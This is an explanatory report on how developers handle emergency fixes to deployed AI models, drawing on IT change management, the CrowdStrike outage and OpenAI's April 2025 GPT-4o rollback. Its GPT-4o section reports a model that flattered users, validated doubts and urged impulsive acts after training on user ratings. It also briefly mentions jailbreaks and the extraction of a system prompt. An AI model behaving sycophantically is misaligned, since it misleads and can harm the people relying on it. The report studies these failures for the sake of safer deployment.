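# Emergency changes to deployed AI models and the safety review they skip

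## What an emergency change is, in IT and in a deployed AI model

An emergency change is a change to a running system that its operators make with shortened approval because waiting for the normal process would cause unacceptable harm. The term comes from IT departments, which use it for changes such as a security patch that cannot wait for next week's approval meeting. Developers of AI models face the same situation when someone finds a harmful behaviour in a model that the public is already using. An attacker may cause the behaviour with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. The model may also behave harmfully without any attacker, for example by encouraging a user's delusions.

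The developer can then release a fix within hours, after whatever tests fit into that time. Or it can leave the harmful behaviour live while it carries out a full re-evaluation, which means repeating on the changed model all the safety tests that its original release required. A hurried fix may miss a slightly reworded version of the attack. It may also cause a regression (a new fault, or the return of an old one) or over-refusal, where the model turns away harmless requests. If the developer waits, people go on using the jailbreak, and if it is public, more of them do so each day. Taking the model offline until the fix has passed its tests avoids both problems, but everyone who relies on the model loses access in the meantime.

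### What a developer can change, and how fast

A public AI service runs on a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. The developer adds a system prompt, usually one or more safety classifiers, and software that routes each request to a model. A fix can change any of these parts, including the weights. The times below are orders of magnitude and assume that the developer has the tools ready.

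| Layer | What the developer does | Rough time to put live |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Edits the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | Minutes |
| Safety classifier | Changes the blocking threshold, adds a rule, or retrains the classifier | Minutes for a threshold or rule, hours to days for retraining |
| Internal activations | Corrects or monitors the numbers that the model computes while it runs | Hours to days |
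| Weights | Trains a small set of added weights, or retrains the existing ones | Days, sometimes weeks |
| Rollback | Returns the service to an earlier version that was already reviewed | Minutes to hours |
| Fallback | Sends some or all requests to a weaker model | Minutes to hours |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Minutes |

The system prompt is quick to change because it is only text. Someone adds a sentence, and the next conversation begins with it. But the model isn't guaranteed to follow that sentence, because everything else in the conversation also affects its response. A jailbreak that already overcomes the model's training may well overcome one more instruction. The prompt also applies to every user, so a sentence meant to prevent one behaviour can affect unrelated answers.

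A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It typically scores each text and blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests, and innocent requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, lowering the threshold enough to block an extra 0.1% of innocent requests turns away about ten of them for every attack, caught or not. Retraining the classifier on examples of the new jailbreak is more precise, but somebody has to collect or generate those examples first.

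Newer fixes use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its internal layers produce as it processes text. Researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that is associated with a behaviour such as refusing or flattering. Engineers can add or subtract that direction while the model runs, or train a small detector that reads the activations and stops an answer midway. Neither method changes the weights, so the fix is as easy to switch off as on. But a direction found from a few hundred examples is seldom specific to one behaviour, and a large change along it makes the model's answers worse in general.

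To change the weights, the developer pairs examples of the attack with the response it wants and trains the model further on them. The developer can alter the original weights or leave them intact and store the result as a small add-on. Of all these fixes, changing the weights comes closest to removing the flaw from the model itself, but its side effects are the hardest to foresee. The same weights serve every task, so training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it responds to others that nobody thought to test.

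A developer can also leave the flaw unrepaired and replace or withdraw the model. A rollback restores an earlier version that has already been through review, but it also restores that version's faults and doesn't help if the jailbreak works on both versions. A fallback switches users to a weaker model, which may still be jailbroken but can do less damage. Withdrawing the model is technically trivial but hurts the developer's business.

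All seven options depend on the developer running the model on servers it controls. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

### Why full re-evaluation takes longer than a patch

Developers can speed up some safety tests for a leading model more than others. Automated tests measure how often the model answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, across thousands of requests. With enough computing power, a developer can finish these in hours. Tests of dangerous capabilities take longer because the model works through long tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and specialists read and grade its work. The developer then asks red teams, including some people from outside the company, to attack the model. Finally, someone writes up the results, and someone with authority accepts them.

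Adding computers shortens the first part but has little effect on the last two. A red team's failure to break a model shows very little after one afternoon and becomes informative only after days of trying. A patch can therefore be ready within an hour, while gathering the evidence about it takes weeks.

In ordinary software, a small change often needs only a small test, because engineers can trace which parts of a program depend on an altered line. Nobody can yet trace the effects of an altered weight in that way. Even a new system prompt, which leaves the weights alone, changes the conditions under which the developer ran its earlier tests. Someone has to judge how much of the old evidence still holds, and in an emergency that person decides quickly and has a stake in the answer.

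### Standard, normal and emergency changes

IT departments use established terms for how much approval a change needs. Many of these terms come from ITIL, the Information Technology Infrastructure Library, which is widely used guidance on running IT services. A standard change is a routine, low-risk type of change approved in advance. A normal change goes through full assessment, testing and approval before release, and an emergency change goes through a shortened version of that process.

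Changes to models fit this scheme reasonably well. A developer that adds newly reported attacks to a classifier's training data every week by a fixed procedure could treat each update as a standard change. A new version of the model is a normal change. A same-day edit to the system prompt to stop a jailbreak that is spreading online is an emergency change.

Urgent changes are hard to separate from emergency changes, but organisations draw the line in similar places. The *Change Management Policy* (2026) of the IRS, the US tax authority, limits emergency changes to those that resolve or mitigate incidents of its two top priorities, or that prevent significant degradation of a service. *Emergency Change (process ST 2.4)*, from the software company Micro Focus, reserves them for repairing an error that is already seriously harming the business. An improvement that the business wants at once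 is a normal change with a high priority. *Emergency Changes*, the procedure of the British supercomputing service Isambard, also allows changes that prevent a critical incident, and warns staff against using the procedure for work that is urgent but not critical.

These definitions suit outages better than jailbreaks. When a server is down, everyone can see that there is an emergency and when it ends. A jailbroken model still answers its other users normally, so someone has to judge whether there is an emergency by estimating how many people know the trick and how much harm they could do with it.

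### A worked example: the University of Central Florida

The University of Central Florida (UCF) has published its rules for IT changes in unusual detail. The current version of its IT department's general change policy, UCF IT (2016), dates from October 2018. A separate operating procedure, UCF IT (2016), last revised in March 2023, covers the emergency change advisory board (ECAB), a small group convened at short notice to approve or reject an emergency change.

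The emergency route skips parts of the university's normal approval process. Normally, the change advisory board (CAB) meets every Wednesday, with at least half of its voting members present. It reviews the risks, the proposed dates, the communication plan and the back-out plan, which sets out how to return the system to its previous working state if the change goes wrong. Approval must be unanimous, and a single vote against sends the change to the chief operating officer.

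Any member of the IT staff can request a change. A department manager, acting as change manager, then classifies it as normal or emergency based on whether delay would expose the university to significant financial, regulatory or security risk. Under the policy, a change does not qualify as an emergency because its owner missed the board's meeting or because the board delayed it by sending it back for rework. Each emergency change also needs a linked incident record so that the board can later read the history of the problem.

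During business hours the procedure runs as follows:

1. The change owner, the employee responsible for seeing the change through, files an emergency record in the ticketing system and contacts the change manager.
2. The change manager reviews the record and approves it.
3. The change owner sets up a video meeting, invites every ECAB member, and keeps phoning or texting them until at least two respond.
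4. At the meeting, the change owner or a technical expert presents the change.
5. The members present approve or reject it in the ticketing system.

Seven positions on the board have a vote, including the chief information security officer, but any two members are enough to decide on an emergency change. Outside business hours, the manager on duty may approve a planned emergency change alone "if comfortable", without the unanimous board decision normally required. The manager may ask the board for guidance but does not have to.

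The ECAB has to weigh impact, risk, resources and urgency, but neither document sets a minimum test for an emergency change or requires a back-out plan specifically for one. Micro Focus's process lets staff reduce testing, or in extreme cases drop it, if immediate delivery requires that. Oddly, the board in that process approves the change before the change owner has designed the solution or decided whether to test it. Isambard asks its emergency board to cover the same ground as for a normal change, only faster and by word of mouth. The members ask what happens if nobody acts, whether some other measure would do, what else the change might affect, and what happens if it fails. They also look for clear test and back-out plans "if they are possible". The IRS, by contrast, requires a validated way of rolling back or recovering for every change it implements, including emergency changes.

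At UCF, the owner of a planned emergency change files a record before the change is made. When the need is immediate, staff restore the service first and write the record afterwards. That is sensible during an outage, but the university's measure of its change process cannot show how often it happens. UCF uses a success rate, which is the number of successful changes divided by the number submitted, excluding those cancelled. An emergency change recorded afterwards still counts as successful if it otherwise meets the criteria.

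The full CAB reviews every emergency change afterwards. This retrospective review, as the term is used here, covers both the change and the decision to treat it as an emergency. The board could do the review at its weekly meetings, but the policy sets no deadline and does not specify what members should ask. The IRS has stricter rules for this review. Staff may complete the risk assessment after the change and may depart from the usual separation of duties if they document and justify doing so. However, a post-implementation review is mandatory for every emergency change, and nobody may close the record until the required reviews are complete.

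### How the emergency route goes wrong

Practitioners have complained for years that the emergency category is misused, but they have rarely measured the misuse. Their most common complaint is that people label badly planned changes as urgent. KnowledgeLeader, a resource site for auditors, treats a high number of emergency changes as a symptom of poor planning. UCF's policy forbids staff from using the ECAB for a change that missed the regular meeting. The rule appears twice, partly in capitals, which suggests that staff have tried to do this.

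A second complaint is that the approval can be a formality. Joe the IT Guy, in the practitioner's blog post *ITSM 101*, describes the ECAB as something of a "rubber stamp" that helps a change manager cover their back. When someone wakes a senior manager at two in the morning with a fault and a ready-made repair, the easy answer is yes. The post recommends that members start by assuming the answer is no. They should ask what happens to the business if nobody makes the change, work out the latest time the repair could start and still prevent the damage, and use all the time until then to investigate. That deadline is often later than the caller suggested, and sometimes the problem turns out not to be an emergency and staff can handle it through a safer channel.

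In February 2021 the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a review of over one million changes that a sample of financial firms had made to their live systems in 2019. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and the regulator suggested that they might be working as a kind of flight control, sequencing changes without checking them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that at some firms the board had not rejected a single change. A high approval rate does not prove that a board is idle, since teams may drop or repair weak proposals before they reach it, but a board that has never rejected a change is harder to defend. These were ordinary boards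 with time to prepare, and there is little reason to expect two people on a hastily arranged call to refuse more often.

The same review contains the best available figures on how often emergency changes fail. According to Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.5% of emergency changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major changes.

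The 1.5% failure rate for emergency changes is not enough to show that the shortened route does no harm. The FCA could not say why the rate was so low, and Simmons & Simmons relay two guesses. Firms may be more alert to risk during an emergency, or an incident may often be open already when staff make the change. If further trouble is recorded under the existing incident, it is not counted as a failure of the change, and the 1.5% is too low. Many emergency changes may also be small repairs, which could well fail less often, even when made in haste, than large projects prepared for months. A fair test would compare emergency changes with normal changes of similar size, but these figures do not include that comparison.

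Although failures were rare, the 1.6% came to more than 13,767 incidents, 14% of which affected customers. Failed changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity, a figure the FCA put first in its summary.

Audit reports show how reviews and record-keeping lapse, though mostly for changes in general. The inspector general of the US Postal Service, USPS OIG (2023), drew a random sample of 190 software change requests from the 1,328 on file for the service's engineering systems in 2015. Managers had carried out a risk assessment for none of them. Seven (just under 4%) had bypassed the required approval, 32 were awaiting a decision, and 28 had been approved but not implemented after more than three years. A separate USPS OIG audit of the PostalOne! application found that the service could improve how it closes changes and reports on incidents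 afterward. Neither audit isolates emergency changes, but together they show that people skip steps and leave records open even when there is no rush.

Florida Auditor General's *Florida Accounting Information Resource Subsystem (FLAIR) and Selected Information Technology General Controls* (2026) illustrates why a later review may not make up for a missing earlier one. Auditors examined changes to the state's accounting software. For one component, the responsible department did not review code before release because the only developer who understood the code was also the one writing it. No one compared the released code with the changes that managers had authorised, either. Managers told the auditors they had believed that user reviews after release would catch unauthorised code, but the auditors called that belief mistaken. Users can tell whether a program does its job, but that doesn't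 show them what else someone has altered. Similarly, watching a patched AI model answer ordinary questions correctly reveals little about what the patch did elsewhere.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *IT Change Management, 3rd Edition* tells auditors to sample emergency changes and check that each met the definition of a genuine emergency and that the proper controls operated from start to finish. It also calls for a review after each change and suggests that organisations track the number and percentage of emergency changes, but it gives no threshold above which the percentage should cause alarm. *IT Change Management, 4th Edition* replaced the guide in March 2026. Results from such samples would show how often organisations label other changes as emergencies, but published results are hard to find, so for now the claim that misuse is widespread rests on practitioners' opinions.

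### The case against approval boards

A large body of survey research provides evidence against the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that a board's approval is worth having and that an emergency change gives up something valuable by shortening it. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google, surveys software professionals about how their organisations release software and how well it goes. *Accelerate* (2019), DORA's State of DevOps report for that year, compared organisations that require an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes with those that use a lighter process. Respondents with formal approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers in delivering software. The report also looked for the intended benefit of formal approval, a lower rate of failed changes, and found no evidence of it.

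According to one hypothesis, requiring several approvals for each release makes failures more likely, because teams release less often and put more into each release. A larger batch has a larger effect on the live system and more places where a fault could go unnoticed. DORA's data supported this hypothesis. If so, an organisation that responds to a bad release by adding another approval makes another bad release more likely.

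An earlier book by some of the same researchers, also called *Accelerate* (Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, 2018), went further. As quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the book reports that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and had no correlation with the rate of failed changes. It judges outside approval to be worse than having no approval process at all. *The New Change Management*, from the separate research firm Forrester, also found no correlation between sending every change to a board and the rate of failed changes.

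The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against review than it looks, because DORA's measure of performance includes how quickly and how often a team delivers. Approval takes time, so part of the result is close to true by definition. The absence of any effect on failure rates is a more serious challenge to review, but that finding comes from surveys, and cause could run the other way. An organisation with fragile systems has more reason to set up a strict board, and could have average failure rates with the board and worse ones without it. The FCA's data, which come from firms' records of changes and incidents as well as questionnaires, are mixed. Firms that released often had fewer incidents from change, as DORA would predict, but so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. None of this research examines emergency changes separately.

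DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still advises teams to have a colleague review each change during development, with the development platform recording the comments and the approval. This preserves the rule that nobody approves their own work. Automated tests run on every change, and close monitoring picks up faults soon after release. The board continues to coordinate teams, improve the process and decide the larger trade-offs between speed and risk. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be among the elite performers.

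ITIL has moved the same way. The change guidance in its fourth edition no longer mentions an ECAB, according to Joe the IT Guy's *Emergency Changes*. Like all changes, emergency changes need approval from a "change authority", which the organisation chooses.

DORA advises making the regular change process fast and reliable enough to handle emergency changes too. An organisation that managed this would have little use for a separate emergency route beyond some form of break-glass access. This is a logged override that lets an authorised person bypass a technical control in an emergency. People would also have little reason to label routine changes as emergencies, because the regular process would already be fast.

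A model developer can partly follow this advice. It can require a second engineer to approve every edit to a system prompt, and it can run its automated safety tests on each change before release, at any hour. Those two steps would catch many of the mistakes that people make in a hurry. But DORA's approach relies on tests that find faults quickly, and for models the slowest tests are those for faults nobody has thought of yet. A red team can't do a week's work in the hour before a patch is released. However good the normal process becomes, some fixes will be released before this testing is done, so the developer has to decide beforehand who may release them and when the remaining tests must be done.

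## CrowdStrike, July 2024: a fast update channel with weaker checks

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike decided in advance, by type of file, which changes it could release quickly. Its main product, Falcon, watches for attacks on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 a small update to Falcon crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems failed. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once, without the staged rollout it used for the Falcon software itself, because it regarded the file as settings rather than code.

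### Two routes for updates

Falcon runs on each computer as a program called the sensor. Part of the sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe the whole machine and is harder for an attacker to disable. But an error in the kernel can crash the computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. The slower one was for new versions of the sensor. Engineers ran automated and manual tests, installed the new version on CrowdStrike's own computers, released it to early adopters, and then offered it to everyone. Customers could run the newest version or stay one or two versions behind, and could choose differently for different groups of machines.

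CrowdStrike used the faster route for Rapid Response Content, files containing patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for. These files let CrowdStrike respond to attackers' changing techniques without releasing a new sensor. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told the House Committee on Homeland Security in September 2024 that it sent out 10 to 12 such updates a day (*An Outage Strikes*, hearing record, 2025). A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then distributed it in one session to all customers, who could not delay it.

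### How the update crashed Windows

Each pattern is a completed copy of a form that engineers have built into the sensor. CrowdStrike calls the form a template type and the completed copy a template instance. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a template type for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike delivered the instances in a file known as Channel File 291. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure from there:

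1. The definition of the new template type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. No check compared the two numbers when engineers built the sensor.
2. Every test instance had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor had no need to read the 21st value and the tests did not reveal that it was missing.
3. On 5 March the template type passed a stress test, and CrowdStrike released the first instance to customers. It released three more in April. These also left the 21st value unread, and all four worked.
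4. On 19 July CrowdStrike prepared two more instances. One had a specific pattern in the 21st field, so the sensor would now have to read the value.
5. The Content Validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, as the definition stated, and passed both instances. CrowdStrike did not try them out in a running sensor.
6. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC. When Windows next notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read past the end of the list. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. What it found there was not a valid memory address, and when it tried to use it as one, Windows crashed.

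The error was in the sensor, which had been through the slower route with all its tests and its staged rollout. The update followed the definition, although CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) makes it sound faulty by saying only that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21. The sensor's tests could hardly have found the error, because they used only wildcards in the 21st field. CrowdStrike had tested the sensor with the files that existed at the time, and each later file created a combination that it had not tested.

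CrowdStrike said it released the July instances without further testing because of the stress test in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of the four earlier instances. None of these was evidence about the 21st field. The earlier instances worked because they did not trigger the fault.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected machines that connected later, but many that had already crashed could not restart properly, and at first someone had to repair each one by hand. Automated repairs began on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. CrowdStrike notes that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The insurance company Parametrix put the losses at $5.4 billion and estimated that the crash had affected a quarter of Fortune 500 companies.

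### How the fast route became a permanent exemption

CrowdStrike released the 19 July update "as part of regular operations", according to its preliminary review, to gather data on possible new attack techniques. There was no emergency. Testing the update on the company's own computers for a day would have delayed that data by a day. Nobody had to explain why that delay was unacceptable, because every file of this type took the fast route.

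In ITIL's terms, CrowdStrike was treating these files as standard changes, which must be low-risk. It assumed the files were low-risk because of their format, although any of them could change what its software did inside the kernel on millions of machines. It would have done better to judge the risk by how much damage a faulty file could do and how many machines would receive it before anyone noticed.

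CrowdStrike had a respectable defence. Attackers move quickly, and Meyers said in his written statement that the company had used its validation process for a decade without a comparable incident. It was releasing 10 to 12 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year, so a success rate like the one the University of Central Florida calculates would have been nearly perfect on 18 July and still nearly perfect a week later. Such a rate counts each failure once, whether it affects one machine or 8.5 million. Because CrowdStrike sent every file to everyone, any failure could affect its whole customer base.

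Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company had not treated content updates as code "because they were strictly configuration information". It now treats them as code, though he did not believe this was an industry standard. Representative Eric Swalwell recalled in a written statement that another security company, Symantec, had crashed Windows machines with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally, built an automatic rollback and removed code from the kernel. CrowdStrike already used a staged rollout for its own sensor.

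### What the remedies cost in speed

CrowdStrike's remedies range from a check that takes no time during an update to a rollout that deliberately makes most customers wait. The dates below come from its root cause analysis. The delays are estimates based on how each remedy works, since CrowdStrike did not publish any.

| Remedy | Date | Delay to each update |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of fields with the number of values when building the sensor | In use from 27 July 2024 | None |
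| Make the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it | Added 25 July, general release due by 9 August | Negligible |
| Test every field of each template type with something other than a wildcard | In use by 6 August | None, but new template types take longer to develop |
| Add checks to the Content Validator | Due by 19 August | Probably seconds |
| Test every new template instance before release | In use by 6 August | Depends on the tests |
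| Release in stages, with a wait and a check at each stage | In use by 6 August | The length of all the stages together |
| Let customers choose when and where to install updates | In use by 6 August | As long as the customer chooses |

Checking the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and so would comparing the two numbers when building the sensor. Neither of these simple checks would have slowed the response to a new attack. Staged rollout takes longer and would not have prevented the first crashes, but it would have limited them to a small group of machines. It also protects against errors that nobody has thought to check for, which the simple checks mostly don't.

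IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reported that by late September CrowdStrike was reviewing updates more intensively but still releasing 10 to 12 a day. That rate doesn't show how long each update took to reach the last customer, which matters more in an attack than the number released.

The new arrangement also leaves some of the choice between speed and safety to customers. They can join the early adopters, wait for general release, wait longer, or refuse the updates. Meyers suggested the early group for test machines and a longer wait for critical systems, but warned that machines that wait lack the latest information about threats. Before July 2024 CrowdStrike sent every update as if it were urgent. Meyers said the company now cannot override a customer's choice, however great the danger. This removes an override that staff could misuse, but customers'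 most important machines may be the last to get protection during a real attack.

### Comparison with prompt and classifier updates

CrowdStrike released Falcon's machine-learning models by the slower route, as part of the sensor, and only the pattern files by the faster one. An AI developer divides its changes in much the same way if it fully evaluates new weights but edits system prompts and classifier rules within minutes. Either a prompt or a blocking threshold can affect every conversation on the service, though both are easy to think of as configuration.

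Developers can also easily repeat CrowdStrike's mistake about old tests with a model, because each edit to the prompt creates a combination that their earlier tests did not cover. If the previous 50 edits caused no trouble, that gives some reassurance about similar edits but very little about an edit on a new subject. A failure like the validator's is also possible, because an engineer who misjudges how the model will interpret a new instruction may write tests based on the same misjudgement, and the instruction will pass.

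The comparison is weakest on detection. A crashed computer is obvious, and CrowdStrike withdrew its file within 78 minutes. A model that has got worse keeps answering, and most of its answers may be as good as before. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day and tries a new prompt on 1% of them. If the prompt causes one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations, the trial would produce about one a day, and someone would have to find it among 100,000 conversations. Releasing the prompt to everyone would produce about 100 a day. The trial would therefore reduce the harm a hundredfold, but it might give no warning before the developer widened it.

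AI developers also lack an equivalent of CrowdStrike's easiest remedies. A program can check with certainty whether a list has a 21st value, but nobody can yet write one that proves a new sentence in a system prompt will have no harmful effect elsewhere. Developers therefore have to rely more on sampling the model's answers and on the slow forms of testing.

Recovery is easier for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restore the old prompt centrally without anyone having to visit 8.5 million machines. Restoring it does not help people who have already acted on a harmful answer. A staged rollout is less useful when the change is meant to block a jailbreak, since an attacker may need only one account that hasn't received the fix.

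### The outages of November 2026

Since 2024, AI has made it more dangerous to delay installing a security patch. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes organisations rushing to repair flaws that AI tools have uncovered, and sometimes causing new faults. The report appeared after a series of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA).

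The NSA's outage is the clearest example of a patch causing trouble. In October, developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released patches for serious flaws. Attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws four days earlier (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The NSA advised organisations to patch immediately or go offline. On 17 November its own internal network for classified communications failed, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that patching PHP had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. The disruption lasted three days (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

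The NSA said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. This is compatible with Clayton's account, since an agency can install an urgent patch during scheduled maintenance, but it leaves unclear how hurried the work was. AI's role is also uncertain. Grantham-Philips and colleagues credit AI with helping to find the PHP flaws, but Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote during the outage that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability involved.

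The evidence that hurried patching caused the other large outages is weaker. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that security work on PHP led to some smaller outages and delays, but they don't attribute the failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple or the aviation authority to that work.

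Microsoft's outage also resembles CrowdStrike's in that the fault had been present for months. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traced it to a summer update. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect made servers unresponsive only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the email servers' gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considered this combination normal. A staged rollout lasting a few days would probably have missed this defect, and could also miss a change in a model's behaviour that appears only when users raise an unusual subject.

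Brett Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to let patches "bake in", waiting for other organisations to find out whether the patches broke anything. Goldstein (2026) argues in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that waiting is now too risky. One reason is that attackers can work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it repairs. Google has found attackers using language models to do this, so an organisation that waits may be more exposed after the patch comes out than before.

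Goldstein's argument is convincing for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, as with PHP, but less so as a rule for every patch. Microsoft repaired nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November, and an organisation that rushed out all of those repairs would be permanently exempting updates from its full checks, much as CrowdStrike did. If every organisation did this, none would wait long enough to avoid the faults that the first to install a patch discovered.

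## GPT-4o, April 2025: an urgent prompt change followed by a rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI made a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Unlike CrowdStrike's faulty file, which skipped that company's staged rollout, the update passed OpenAI's normal review, including a trial on a small number of users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce this behavior, then rolled the model back.

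### From release to rollback

The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. When chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users, OpenAI was still working on it for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

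OpenAI had expected users to barely notice the update. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentioned memory, problem-solving in science and "subtle changes" in how the model responded. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users did notice. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential.

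OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter post on the rollback.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main score that limited sycophancy.

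The finished update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations between experienced staff and the model | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked release |
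| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI did measure some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a release. It reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products. Because the review did not test for sycophancy, OpenAI would probably have approved the update even after another month of the same checks.

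The A/B test was misleading because flattery improved the results. OpenAI had used users' ratings as part of both training and testing, so the test shared the bias that had caused the fault. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness, since it relied on the same wrong definition as the file it was checking. A staged rollout can stop a bad update only if someone is measuring what has gone wrong.

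OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account, citing three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results, but then the review would have left out its most useful finding.

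OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, a measure that had become important to the product team. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) is fairly sympathetic to the decision. Testers often find something odd about a new model without being able to say what, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. In this case, the testers' doubts also had to be weighed against what Lambert estimates were hundreds of measurements, most of them favourable.

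But this update was not urgent. Holding it for a week to find out what the testers disliked would only have delayed modest improvements. At the University of Central Florida, one vote against an ordinary IT change sends it to a senior executive. OpenAI's testers had no comparable power, and the company later said its decision to release the update was wrong.

### What the prompt change did

OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a well-known jailbreaker had extracted the versions used before and after the fix. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, compared them. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be warm yet honest, be direct, and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

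The first public explanation of this change was wrong. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an "antidote". Willison blamed the old wording, then added a correction after OpenAI confirmed that it was not the cause. Other observers reported that the phrase about the user's vibe had been in the prompt for much longer. The retrained weights caused the problem, and the new sentences in the prompt were only an attempt to counteract it.

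An emergency fix doesn't have to address the cause, as long as someone keeps looking for it. OpenAI began its rollback the next day. If it had settled for McLaughlin's explanation, it could have stopped looking and kept the faulty weights.

OpenAI wrote that it edited the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. It did not disclose what tests it ran beforehand, who approved the new wording or how much the flattery declined. Its release process included no sycophancy test, so it had no established way to measure any decline. It is also not known whether anyone checked for side effects, such as the model becoming brusque with people in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o, describes system prompts as easy to modify but less effective than further training. They are also easy to modify without permission, which happened in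 the same year at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok.

### Why the rollback needed less testing, and what it restored

OpenAI restored a version from late March that had already passed the company's review and been used by hundreds of millions of people for about four weeks. Instead of searching for faults that nobody has seen, as they must with a new fix, testers of a rollback can start from the faults that people have already reported, then check what has changed around the model since it was last in service.

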